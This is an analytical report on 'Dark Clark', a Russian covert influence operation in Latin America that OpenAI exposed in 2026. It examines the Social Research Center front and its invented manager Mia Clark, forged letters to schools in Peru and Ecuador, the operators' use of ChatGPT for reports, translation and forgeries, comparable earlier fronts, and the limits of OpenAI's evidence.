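# The Social Research Center: a Russian-run research front in Latin America

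## What OpenAI reported in October 2026

The Social Research Center (SRC) presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. It published work by its researchers in Latin America. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that people in Russia appeared to control the SRC through an invented person named Mia Clark, apparently without the researchers' knowledge.

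OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers two cases. The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized online outlets. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark after Mia Clark, included forged official letters to schools, fake leaked documents and false news stories as well as the SRC. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), much of the activity seemed meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both operations. It placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of a six-category scale of reach, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

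### Covert influence operations, false fronts and personas

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gave much the same definition six weeks earlier and added that the operators may also hide their intentions. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported for the cybersecurity news site The Record that much of what the SRC published looked like original research by its own employees. The content can be true, because the deception concerns the source. An accurate article on Indian migrants is still part of a covert operation if the people who commissioned it hide who they are from its readers and its author.

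A false front is an organisation or identity that looks independent but is secretly controlled by its operators. A persona is an invented person through whom operators write, hire or give orders. Dark Clark used both. The SRC hid the operators from readers, who saw a research platform, and the persona Mia Clark hid them from the platform's staff, who saw her as a manager. The staff seem to have known nothing true about Clark, so a reader who got past the SRC to its staff would still have had to get past her to find the people in Russia.

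Front organizations differ in how much real work they do. OpenAI's August report concerned the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel that a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia promoted. Its website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, and much of the academic work on the site appeared to be copied and misattributed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. An outsider could expose a front like that by emailing the people on its list. The same check would not have exposed the SRC, because its researchers existed and would have confirmed that they worked there.

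### The parts of Dark Clark

The SRC and the rest of Dark Clark were different activities, although most headlines conflated them. An SRC researcher may have had nothing to do with a forged letter.

The letters went to schools in two countries. In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him as a fighter for independence, but many others, above all in Poland, revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. In Ecuador, a similar forgery led schools to stage an oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater, according to *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту,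 спрямовану на школи*, a short item on the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews. The Ecuadorian forgery did not involve Ukraine, and its obvious target was Noboa, the sitting president.

The operators also circulated false stories, using ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which appeared online. Antoniuk reported that a few of the claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

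The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their activities and results for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. The SRC, the letters and the false stories all appear in these reports. Without them, a platform on Indian migration and a fake circular about Bandera would have had no visible connection. The reports also allowed OpenAI to describe much that happened outside ChatGPT. OpenAI said that in the majority of cases it did not see the operators use its models to make the campaign content itself.

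### Countries and dates

*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other, unnamed Latin American countries as targets. The school forgeries involved Peru and Ecuador, while the attempts to influence domestic politics were mostly in Argentina and Bolivia. Poland was not listed as a target, but it became a second audience for the Peruvian story.

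The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- 21 May: schools in Peru receive the forged instruction, by BlackSeaNews' account.
- 2 July: a Polish website publishes an article about one of the school events. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responds by suggesting a ban on entry for people who profess support for Bandera, as described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).
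- About two months after the letter: the fraud comes to light in Peru, following an official inquiry from Ukraine's embassy and a warning from the education ministry.
- 25 August: OpenAI publishes its report on the International Burke Institute.
- 8 October: OpenAI publishes its report on Dark Clark and announces the bans.
- 10 November: BlackSeaNews retells the October findings, with details of the school forgeries but no new evidence about who was responsible.

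Before OpenAI said anything in public, Peru's education ministry had warned about the Peruvian forgery and the story had spread to Poland. In October, OpenAI added the claim that people in Russia were responsible. NPR noted that the disclosure provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

### Why Ukraine's standing in Latin America matters to Moscow

No internal document explaining the operators' orders has become public, and OpenAI wrote only of what the activity "appeared" to be for. Russia's reasons to care are still fairly easy to understand.

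One is the vote each Latin American state has in the United Nations General Assembly, where Ukraine has sought condemnation of the invasion since 2022. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore the invasion. In February 2025, a resolution in support of Ukraine passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, including Argentina and Brazil. Many factors besides propaganda influenced those votes, notably a change of policy in Washington, but they show that Latin American support for Ukraine is not fixed.

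Weapons are another, because several armies in the region own Soviet or Russian equipment of a kind Ukraine's forces know how to use. Early in 2024 Ecuador planned to hand some of its old stock to the United States, which intended it for Ukraine. Russia then stopped banana imports from five Ecuadorian exporters, officially because of a pest, and Ecuador's government dropped the plan within weeks. A government that wants to help Ukraine has to defend such losses to its voters, which is harder if they have come to think of Ukraine as a country that honours Nazi collaborators.

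Lautman, who writes a newsletter on Russian influence, points out that Moscow has spent decades using Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Readers can easily discount that accusation when it comes openly from Russia, but a school event in Lima, apparently ordered by the Peruvian authorities, lets a local newspaper discover the Bandera portraits for itself. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, described the practice to NPR as "narrative laundering", in which a fake story or persona creates or spreads propaganda that suits Russia's political agenda. The Polish reaction shows why the theme is also useful outside Latin America. OpenAI interpreted the fake as drawing on old tensions between Ukrainians and Poles and adding to them.

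Dark Clark is only one part of Russian activity in the region. Some of this activity is overt. BlackSeaNews mentions "Russian Houses", Russia's cultural centres abroad, as a channel for growing propaganda in Latin America. The journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported on covert activity in February 2026, when they published an investigation of leaked documents from Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. According to Lautman's summary, the documents showed that the network recruited journalists and paid local media to run stories in Africa and Latin America. OpenAI found signs of a link between Politology and Dark Clark but did not establish one.

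Pairing Africa with Latin America is typical of current research on the subject. The Atlantic Council's *New voices, old friends* (2026), which the Washington think tank published three weeks before OpenAI's report, examines the themes and methods Russia has used on audiences across the "Global South", a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A platform about India and Latin America fits that frame well because it addresses two parts of the Global South. The operators may have chosen the topic for that reason, but this is a guess.

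### A company's account of its own service

OpenAI's report is a company's description of what some customers did with its product. OpenAI can read what the operators typed and what ChatGPT produced for them, but the public has only its summary, so others cannot reanalyse the data. The company says it passed information on the case to the relevant authorities.

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations group does this work. At an OpenAI forum event about operations linked to China, two of its members, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, said that they look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination, and do not try to suppress legitimate political debate. They also use the company's own AI agents to pick out suspicious patterns and support research in open sources. Reports of this kind have become routine. An early one was *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024),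 and by October 2026 the company counted 30 operations exposed in two and a half years.

OpenAI could see in unusual detail what the operators did with ChatGPT, but it could learn what they did without it only from what they wrote afterwards. For example, OpenAI says the operators wrote that they had sent the Peruvian letter from a fake address. Accepting this means trusting that OpenAI described the internal report correctly and that the operators told their superior the truth. The operators had reason not to tell the truth. They took credit for events in which they had no part, and according to BlackSeaNews they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own. OpenAI warned readers not to accept their claims of impact at face value.

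Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI reported. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet, Extra, had reported on one such event at a school, and it traced the Polish article that set off the politician's response. The SRC's articles were public, so anyone could compare them with OpenAI's description. Fact-checks and ministry denials also leave a record. These sources can confirm that events took place and that stories ran, but not who was behind them. Only OpenAI has the records to show that the accounts belonged to people in Russia, who reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (services that disguise a user's location), and that the operators controlled Mia Clark.

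OpenAI inferred the ignorance of the SRC's staff from the evidence it had, and hedged the claim with words like "suggests". The staff are real people whom a journalist could ask, but neither NPR nor Antoniuk quotes any of them.

OpenAI also has an interest in how readers judge its product's role. In the subtitle of its 2024 report, it said that its services had not significantly increased the audience of such operations. In 2026 it wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Both conclusions suit a company that sells AI, though they may well be right. Linvill, who has no such stake, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught. But he was commenting on OpenAI's findings, not on the underlying records.

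Some later accounts state OpenAI's findings more firmly than OpenAI did. BlackSeaNews, which took its item from a site that had taken it from a third, stated as fact that Politology had run the campaign. Antoniuk, writing the day after the report appeared, said that OpenAI had not attributed the campaign to any specific actor and had only pointed to evidence of a connection. BlackSeaNews also says OpenAI believed AI had greatly improved the operation's language, scale and speed, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own sentence about the pre-AI age. Where accounts differ, those that quote OpenAI directly deserve more weight.

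## How the Social Research Center hired staff and published research

The SRC's subject had no obvious connection with Russia, so a researcher whom the platform approached for work on Indian migrants, or on India's relations with a Latin American government, had little reason to suspect Russian involvement. Outside Guyana, Suriname and parts of the Caribbean, Indian communities in the region are small, so a new platform could fairly quickly become one of the few that wrote about them.

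Its name was just as unremarkable, and unrelated institutions use it, including a Social Research Center at the American University in Cairo that dates from the 1950s. Anyone who searches for the Latin American center by name alone could easily accuse the wrong people.

### Mia Clark as an employer

The operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman. This took more than most personas require. An invented commentator on social media only has to post, and an invented journalist, like those in the Iranian operation, mainly has to persuade editors by email. Somebody in Russia, posing as Clark, had to answer any questions about deadlines or late payments for as long as the researchers were employed. Clark could never appear in person, so the operators presumably managed the staff remotely, which few people would find odd after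 the pandemic.

Antoniuk reports that the operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, and Lautman says they used it for translation and editing, among other things. Translation and editing would have helped a Russian speaker manage staff in Latin America, but neither writer states that ChatGPT produced Clark's messages.

According to NPR's summary of the operators' memos, the researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, which are ordinary tasks for a think tank. Clark recruited them, set their assignments and paid them, and the SRC published at least some of their work. Neither NPR nor Lautman explains where Clark found her candidates, what she told them about the SRC's funding or how much she paid. Lautman's word "salaries" suggests continuing jobs, which cost more than buying individual articles.

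Payments to the researchers would be the best lead for anyone checking the story independently. Since 2022, sanctions have cut many Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payment-messaging system, and Visa and Mastercard have stopped serving cards issued in Russia. An operator in Russia paying a researcher in Bolivia, for example, would probably have needed cryptocurrency or a company or helper in a third country. Any of these methods would leave records, some of them held by the researchers.

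The account of the hiring so far comes at least partly from the operators' internal reports, and NPR writes only that the memos "claimed" the operators ran a think tank. The operators took credit for other people's work, and they had reason to claim a respectable research platform too. Still, this claim is more believable than most of what they told their superior. If they asked for money for salaries, someone presumably had to approve it, and a payroll is harder to invent than a role in a distant news event.

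### The articles

OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the SRC. Lautman writes that many contained original research, and Antoniuk writes that much of the material appeared to be the employees' own work rather than AI output. "Original" therefore means that the SRC's staff did the work themselves instead of copying it from another website or having a chatbot write it. Neither writer assesses the quality of the research.

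"Many" and "much" also leave some of the material unaccounted for. It could be reprints, translations or pieces that the operators wrote, and without a count the amount is unknown. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled Burke Institute articles were copied, but Antoniuk and Lautman report no such figure for the SRC.

To expose the SRC, a suspicious reader would have had to look into who owned the platform, who paid for it and whether there was any trace of Mia Clark from before it was created. Writing to the authors, searching for earlier copies of the text or looking for signs of bad translation would not have exposed it.

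### What the staff knew

OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, based its conclusion that the employees acted in good faith on "the available evidence". Most of that evidence must come from the operators' side.

Some of the evidence that the staff did not know whom they were working for is persuasive. If they had known, the operators would have had little need for Mia Clark. The staff also seem to have thought they had a normal job. They interviewed experts and wrote up what they learned, although the operators could have asked knowing accomplices for something more useful to Moscow. The operators wrote the internal reports for their own side, so they had no need to protect the reputations of a few researchers in Latin America.

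But the operators also had a motive to portray the local staff as fooled, because it made them look clever. They knew what they had told the staff but could not know what the staff had guessed. An employee could suspect that a manager was hiding something, and even that her name was false, without thinking of Russia. Others may not have asked. OpenAI's conclusion is about the employees as a group, and it would still be broadly right if one of them had known more than the rest.

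The messages Clark sent the researchers could settle much of this, because they would show what she promised, what she asked for and whether her requests changed over time. Until somebody publishes such evidence, a researcher's byline on the SRC's site is no reason to think that the researcher knowingly helped Russia.

### Whether the SRC attacked Ukraine

Short summaries of Dark Clark often leave the impression that the SRC was an outlet for propaganda against Ukraine. Antoniuk opens by reporting that the Russian and Iranian campaigns spread propaganda through social media, news outlets and a fake research organisation. OpenAI's one-line description of its own report mentions "false-front journalists and a think tank" that operations used to spread "geopolitical messaging". BlackSeaNews goes further, stating that Russian handlers created the SRC to hide and expand the operation, with local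 staff who would produce content suited to local needs.

The details in the longer accounts do not support that impression. Antoniuk attributes the aim of damaging Ukraine's reputation to the operation as a whole, not to the SRC in particular. Antoniuk, Lautman and NPR mention no SRC article that attacked Ukraine, repeated the story about Bandera or cited one of the forged documents. They also do not report that any SRC researcher helped with the letters to schools. The operators' internal reports remain the only known link between the SRC and the forgeries.

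OpenAI's one-line description also covers the Iranian case, and "geopolitical messaging" fairly describes that operation's articles on the conflict between Iran and the United States. As for the claim in BlackSeaNews, it is hard to see how a platform about India could have hidden a letter sent from a fake education-authority address. The word "expand" is more plausible, because the SRC gave the operators people in the region who could carry out tasks for them.

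This does not prove that the SRC's articles were free of Russian influence. India has bought large amounts of Russian oil since 2022 and has declined to take Ukraine's side at the United Nations, so an honest article on Indian foreign policy could easily touch on the war. Clark also chose the assignments, and an editor can slant a publication by deciding what to commission, without changing the text and perhaps without the writers noticing. Someone with access to all of the roughly 60 articles could check for this in a few days.

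### The International Burke Institute

Lautman compares the SRC with the International Burke Institute, the subject of OpenAI's August report. The institute's promoters used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts in English, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Both organisations looked like research bodies but acquired their research in almost opposite ways.

The institute's site claimed that its experts included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them years old. The site presented an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor as the work of a professor at Nottingham, but Cambridge University Press had published it under the name of its real author, a professor emeritus at Bradford. The site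 credited another article, on the governance of migration, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her photograph. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so whoever built the page had probably looked for a photo of Hooper and chosen one of Howell by mistake.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, followed up some of the names for the business magazine Fortune. One woman learned that she was on the site only when the magazine contacted her. Two other listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University with no connection to the institute, found one of her articles copied there under her own name. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that all 34 articles in OpenAI's sample were misattributed, but OpenAI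 wrote only that some of the copies were.

The figure of 34 in 36 also applies only to the articles under experts' names, which seem to have been there mostly for show. The institute's political message was elsewhere on the site, in a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and a series of reports that used the index to disparage France, Germany, the European Union and the United States. An article about Germany called the country's former government the "Svetofor coalition". German speakers call it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine translator probably left the word untranslated from a Slavic draft.

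The Burke Institute evidently used its borrowed authority to make the index look respectable. Nobody has pointed to anything like the index on the SRC's site. The SRC had better scholarship, but published accounts identify no message that it was promoting.

Real people may have worked for the Burke Institute too. OpenAI found online traces of a few people in Israel who seem to have represented it in article submissions and at conferences, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia. They may not have known about those operators, just as the SRC's staff apparently did not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta found that the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared information with it.

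### Peace Data and EBLA, 2020

Russian operators had hired unwitting people through false fronts before. OpenAI likened the SRC to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, the Prigozhin company that interfered in the 2016 American election. NPR, which reports the comparison, does not name the outlet, but the description fits Peace Data. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, worked in 2020 for Graphika, the research firm that analysed the site.

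Peace Data published in English and Arabic and took a left-wing line. Its editors were personas with computer-generated faces. They approached real freelance journalists through job sites and private messages, and paid them by the article. The FBI tipped off Facebook, and in September 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed the accounts that promoted the site. Several of the freelancers then talked to reporters or wrote about their experience, so the evidence that they were deceived does not come only from technology companies. Only about one in twenty of the site's English articles dealt directly with the 2020 American election. The rest criticised wars, corruption and Western governments in terms that many left-wing magazines would have accepted.

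EBLA, short for Eliminating Barriers for the Liberation of Africa, had an office near Accra, Ghana, and called itself a non-governmental organisation. It employed about sixteen people, most of them in their twenties, and gave them mobile phones on which they posted about racism and police violence in the United States. A Ghanaian living in Russia ran the group, and his staff knew him by a false name. CNN exposed EBLA in March 2020 with help from researchers at Clemson University, including Darren Linvill. Some of the employees told CNN that they had not known they were working for Russians. Facebook removed the group's accounts and concluded that people in Ghana and Nigeria, some knowingly and some not, had run the network on behalf of people in Russia.

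Mia Clark is more like Peace Data's invented editors than the manager in Accra, who was a real person and could come to the office. EBLA's experience still raises the question of whether the SRC had someone local between Clark and the researchers. No such person appears in the accounts of Dark Clark.

The three groups also produced different work. Peace Data's freelancers wrote political commentary, and EBLA's staff posted about the most divisive subjects in American politics. Both were useful to Russia as written, even though the writers meant what they said. An article about Indian migrants in Latin America has no obvious use to Russia, so the SRC is harder to explain than its two predecessors.

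### What the operators could gain from the SRC

OpenAI has publicly explained the purpose of such fronts most clearly in the case of the Burke Institute, which it described as an effort to manufacture authority, obscure where favoured narratives came from and build assets that the operators could expand later. Parts of this fit the SRC well, but applying it to the SRC is an inference.

Authority is the easiest part to carry over. A platform with dozens of genuine articles by real people looks more trustworthy than a newly filled one, and reporters like to quote think tanks. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that the operations it has exposed tend to reach further when they place material in real media than when they depend on fake accounts. The SRC could have helped with such placements, but none of the accounts of the SRC describes a newspaper quoting it or reprinting its articles, so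 this use remains a possibility.

The SRC may have been more useful to its operators as a source of contacts. A professor or former diplomat who would ignore a message from a stranger will often talk to a researcher from a small institute, who can then ask for introductions to others. If the memos NPR describes are accurate, the SRC's staff were already interviewing such people. The operators could have collected names, telephone numbers and a sense of who was friendly to Russia, all through staff who had nothing to hide. There is no evidence that they did, and interviews are also a normal part of research on migration.

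The same interviews could have supplied local information. People who forge official letters from several thousand kilometres away need to know how a ministry addresses a school and which disputes are current in a country, things a local researcher already knows. It is unclear from NPR's summary whether the "reports" the staff wrote were just the articles on the site or included papers that went only to Clark. If Clark collected work that she never published, the SRC looks more like a way of gathering information.

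A front's operators can also build an audience first and use it later, which is at least consistent with Peace Data's small share of election articles. Someone who has worked happily for Clark for a year might not balk at a slightly more political assignment. Still, honest employees are awkward for this purpose, because the SRC's researchers could object, resign or talk. The operators had no such problem with the Burke Institute's site, where they could publish anything they liked under a dead man's name.

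The operators may have started the center to have something to report, an explanation that deserves as much weight as the others. They padded their reports to satisfy a superior, and an organisation with employees, interviews and a growing list of publications would give them something true to include, even if hardly anyone read its work. This would explain the harmless subject and the apparent lack of propaganda. The center could still have become useful for the other purposes later.

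The best-supported of these explanations is that the SRC provided access to people, because its staff reportedly talked to experts. The least supported is that the operators were holding the SRC in reserve, because no one has shown that they planned to change what it published.

### After the exposure

The bans of October 2026 took away the operators' ChatGPT accounts but did not close the SRC's website or stop anyone from writing emails as Mia Clark. The October reports by Antoniuk, Lautman, NPR and Bot Mutiny give no web address for the SRC and quote no statement from it. A month later, BlackSeaNews did not report what became of it either. It is unclear whether the site is still up, whether the researchers received their last payments and whether anyone told them who their employer appears to have been.

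A front can keep operating after it is named, as the Burke Institute did. Its website was still online and publishing when the Council on Foreign Relations wrote about it the following week. The institute issued an angry, unsigned statement in response to the French newspaper Le Monde, which had reported OpenAI's findings. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes its main defence, that other people's use of the institute's name or publications is no evidence of cooperation or a common purpose. The statement did not address a denial by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that it was one of the institute's partners. However, someone corrected the byline on the migration article to credit Kate Hooper.

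The SRC's operators would find it harder to keep operating as the Burke Institute did. The institute lost nothing when its listed experts protested, because they had never worked for it. The SRC depended on employees, and any of them who now looks up Mia Clark is likely to find OpenAI's report.

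## What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

Most of the operators' known requests to ChatGPT were for office work. Dubrovsky called it a "digital secretary" in *"Темная Кларк" Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, an article for the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The operators asked it to write up their activities for a superior, to translate and edit, and to draft some forgeries. By one account, they also asked it to find real events they could take credit for.

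Press accounts give no count of these requests. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for the reports. According to NPR, fake material made up a minority of the workload.

### Translation, forgeries and a search for incidents

The operators worked mainly in Russian and their targets read Spanish, so much of what they did probably involved some translation. The categories therefore overlap more than they appear to. If an operator wrote a fake letter in Russian and ChatGPT put it into Spanish, one analyst might count that as translation and another as making campaign content.

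The fake leaked documents and the scripts for audio recordings are the clearest cases of ChatGPT producing the deception itself. Someone still had to make the documents look official and distribute them, and the scripts had to be recorded in a human or synthetic voice. Antoniuk does not report that ChatGPT produced any of the audio. Some of this material circulated online, so it probably affected the public more directly than anything else the operators asked for.

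The request to find real incidents is the oddest and the least well documented, since only BlackSeaNews mentions it, at third hand. But it fits the operators' habit of taking credit for events they had not caused. An operator who had achieved little that month could ask ChatGPT for recent scandals in Bolivia, pick one that suited Russia and report it as a success.

Two broader descriptions are less well supported. BlackSeaNews lists planning among the uses but gives no example. A sentence in Antoniuk's article can be read as saying that ChatGPT helped set up the SRC, but the details that follow cover only who controlled the center and who did its research. The sentence would also make sense if ChatGPT had only translated or edited text for the SRC.

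### What OpenAI did not see

In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to make the campaign content, so for a typical incident it had an operator's account of what happened but no draft of the letter or story.

The operators, or colleagues without ChatGPT accounts, may have written the missing drafts themselves. They may instead have used another company's model, or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI never connected to the group. Some of the drafts never existed, because the operators had nothing to do with the events they claimed as their work.

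OpenAI had reported a similar case earlier in the year. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

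OpenAI was reporting only on the use of its own models, so other AI tools may have written the rest of Dark Clark's material.

### The internal reports

The internal reports show that the operators answered to a superior, unlike a group of enthusiasts acting on their own. The superior is unidentified and might have been a manager in the same office, a client or an official. There may have been more than one.

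The fullest example is the operators' account of the Peruvian letter, which is organized much like a public relations firm's report to a client. The operators first described writing to schools from a fake address. As proof that this had worked, they wrote, by Lautman's account, that some schools had followed the instructions and sent back photographs. They ended with the publicity, which consisted of articles in the Peruvian and Polish press.

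The operators also made claims about the SRC and its researchers, a false story about the Argentine president, graffiti in Buenos Aires and rumours about bank withdrawals in Bolivia. They did not distinguish their own work from work they had borrowed, because they did not want their superior to notice the borrowing.

Lautman jokes that Russian propagandists have found that AI can help them impress their bosses. A boss in Russia cannot easily tell whether people in La Paz think worse of Ukraine than they did in the spring, and even an honest operator would struggle to measure it. But the boss can count articles and look at photographs. If money or jobs depend on those counts, operators will inflate them. The boss may not want to check too closely, because he probably has to report results to his own superiors.

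Leaked files published in 2024 showed that staff at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind a network of counterfeit Western news sites, collected Western articles exposing their work and counted them as evidence of success. Russian operators could likewise cite OpenAI's report on Dark Clark as an achievement.

ChatGPT makes padding easier, though it did not create the habit. Before chatbots, an operator who wanted to claim other people's work had to find a suitable event, read about it in Spanish and write a convincing account in official Russian. ChatGPT can now help with each step.

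### How OpenAI checked the claims

OpenAI compared the internal reports with the public material it could find. The Peruvian and Polish stories about the school events matched the reports, so the operators had not invented the coverage, but this does not show who caused it.

An operator could read about a strange event at a school in Lima and later claim responsibility for it, and the claim would match the newspaper reports because it was based on them. Checking claims against public records is a good way to catch invented events, but it is much less effective against what these operators did, which was falsely taking credit for real ones.

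Some evidence could separate the two. If an operator drafted a fake document in ChatGPT before it appeared online, the timing would tie the operators to it. Details that no newspaper had printed would also help. The schools' photographs might be such evidence, because only the people who controlled the fake address would have received the replies, although a school might also have posted the same pictures on its Facebook page. If BlackSeaNews is right that the operators asked for incidents to claim, that request would be a strong reason to doubt whatever appeared in the next report.

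The evidence is stronger for the forgeries drafted with ChatGPT than for the more numerous successes the operators described, because OpenAI could see the operators drafting the forgeries. For the successes, it had to rely on the operators' word or look for outside support.

The problem is common in OpenAI's investigations. The February report also covers a romance scam run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, their estimate of how much money they could take at the end. The reports suggested hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day, figures that OpenAI published with a warning that it could not verify them.

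### Why the most private use gave the most away

Someone forging a letter wants to hide who wrote it, so they think about what a head teacher in Lima will notice and remove anything that looks foreign, as the International Burke Institute's promoters did with their English posts. Someone writing an internal report, however, wants their own side to know who did the work, how they did it and what came of it, and has no reason to disguise any of this.

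The two uses therefore gave OpenAI very different amounts of information. A batch of social media comments shows what somebody wanted to say that day and possibly which accounts posted it. The operators' reports covered several countries and described work, done by email and through hired staff, that had never passed through ChatGPT. If the same people had used ChatGPT only to polish the Spanish of a letter to schools, OpenAI might have seen little more than an odd request about Ukrainian history.

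In the Chinese case, OpenAI learned from one user's status reports of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. It then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described.

An operator who asks ChatGPT to edit a report gives a foreign company a description of a secret operation, including its results. Operators may be slow to see the danger because editing feels harmless. It involves no victim or public lie, and the request looks like millions of others from office workers. It is also unlikely to meet the kind of refusal that stopped the Chinese user's plan. Linvill was referring to this use of ChatGPT when he told NPR that the shortcut helped get the Russians caught.

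The operators wrote the internal reports for a friendly reader who was also their boss, which makes them revealing but unreliable. The reports are probably better evidence of methods, such as the use of fake email addresses, than of results, such as an outcry, which the operators had more reason to invent.

### What AI added

OpenAI compared Dark Clark with operations from before AI. This is partly consistent with the account in BlackSeaNews, which also reports the company as saying that AI created no fundamentally new lines of attack. The two accounts differ on whether AI much improved the language, scale and speed of the work, and some of those three claims are better supported than others.

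Language is the strongest case for ChatGPT's usefulness to the operation. In 1984 the KGB sent letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan to African and Asian Olympic committees to frighten them away from the Los Angeles Games, and American officials cited linguistic analysis when they exposed the fraud. With ChatGPT, a Russian speaker forging a Spanish circular today can avoid many of the mistakes that gave away older forgeries. This would have been useful to Dark Clark, but it is hard to say how much difference it made, because local researchers seem to have written most of the SRC's articles, which were the operation's longest and most polished texts.

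The evidence on speed is indirect. ChatGPT surely saved the operators time on their reports to superiors, and perhaps on the forgeries. Faster reports would have put more propaganda in front of Peruvians only if the operators used the saved time for other work, and nobody has shown that they did.

The claim about scale has the least support. Outsiders know of some forged letters, a modest number of false stories and a little over sixty articles from Dark Clark, which a small office could have produced twenty years ago. Using AI for scale looks more like another case in the February report, in which accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian group, used ChatGPT to generate batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram then posted these as though they came from different parts of the world.

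Even that scale does not guarantee readers. Some Rybar-linked posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. Ben Nimmo has made this point since OpenAI began publishing these cases. Michigan Public (2024) reported him saying that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main difficulty, distribution. A year later, in WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), he said the operations in that year's report had not generally gained more engagement by using AI.

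Dark Clark used an old method to distribute its material. In Peru, the operators sent it out under an education authority's name, and schools and newspapers spread it for them. A reasonably fluent Spanish speaker with an email account could have done the same in 2005.

DiResta (2026), writing from outside OpenAI for the legal and security site Lawfare, gives AI more credit for helping to produce foreign influence campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta argues that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of these campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion. This is compatible with Nimmo's view, since he also accepts that AI helps with volume and translation.

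Linvill's comments to NPR on the two October cases also help explain the difference in emphasis. He called AI a shortcut for the Russians but thought it had helped the Iranians more, because their articles were written well enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He doubted that an Iranian operation could have done this so easily a few years ago. The claim about better language fits the Iranian operation much better, but a short article that draws general lessons from OpenAI's report can easily apply it to the Russian one too.

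The evidence on Dark Clark favours OpenAI's judgement, although ChatGPT may have improved the operators' Spanish. But OpenAI did not see all of the content. If the operators wrote most of their forgeries with another developer's model, AI helped them more than OpenAI could know, though the letters to schools would still be an old tactic.

### The ban and its limits

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. It does not allow access from Russia, so it could ban the operators without proving that anyone had forged a letter. The operators had used VPNs to get around this restriction and could try again with new accounts.

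Other banned operations have come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes a case study of "recidivist" influence activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts OpenAI had already banned in 2024. A returning group has to spend some time rebuilding its accounts and being more careful about what it types, and OpenAI knows what to look for.

A banned group can also carry on with another company's models. The October edition of the same series, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes an influence operation that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had found and stopped. OpenAI had banned the actor's accounts the year before, but it could link the actor to the new operation only because Anthropic published the details.

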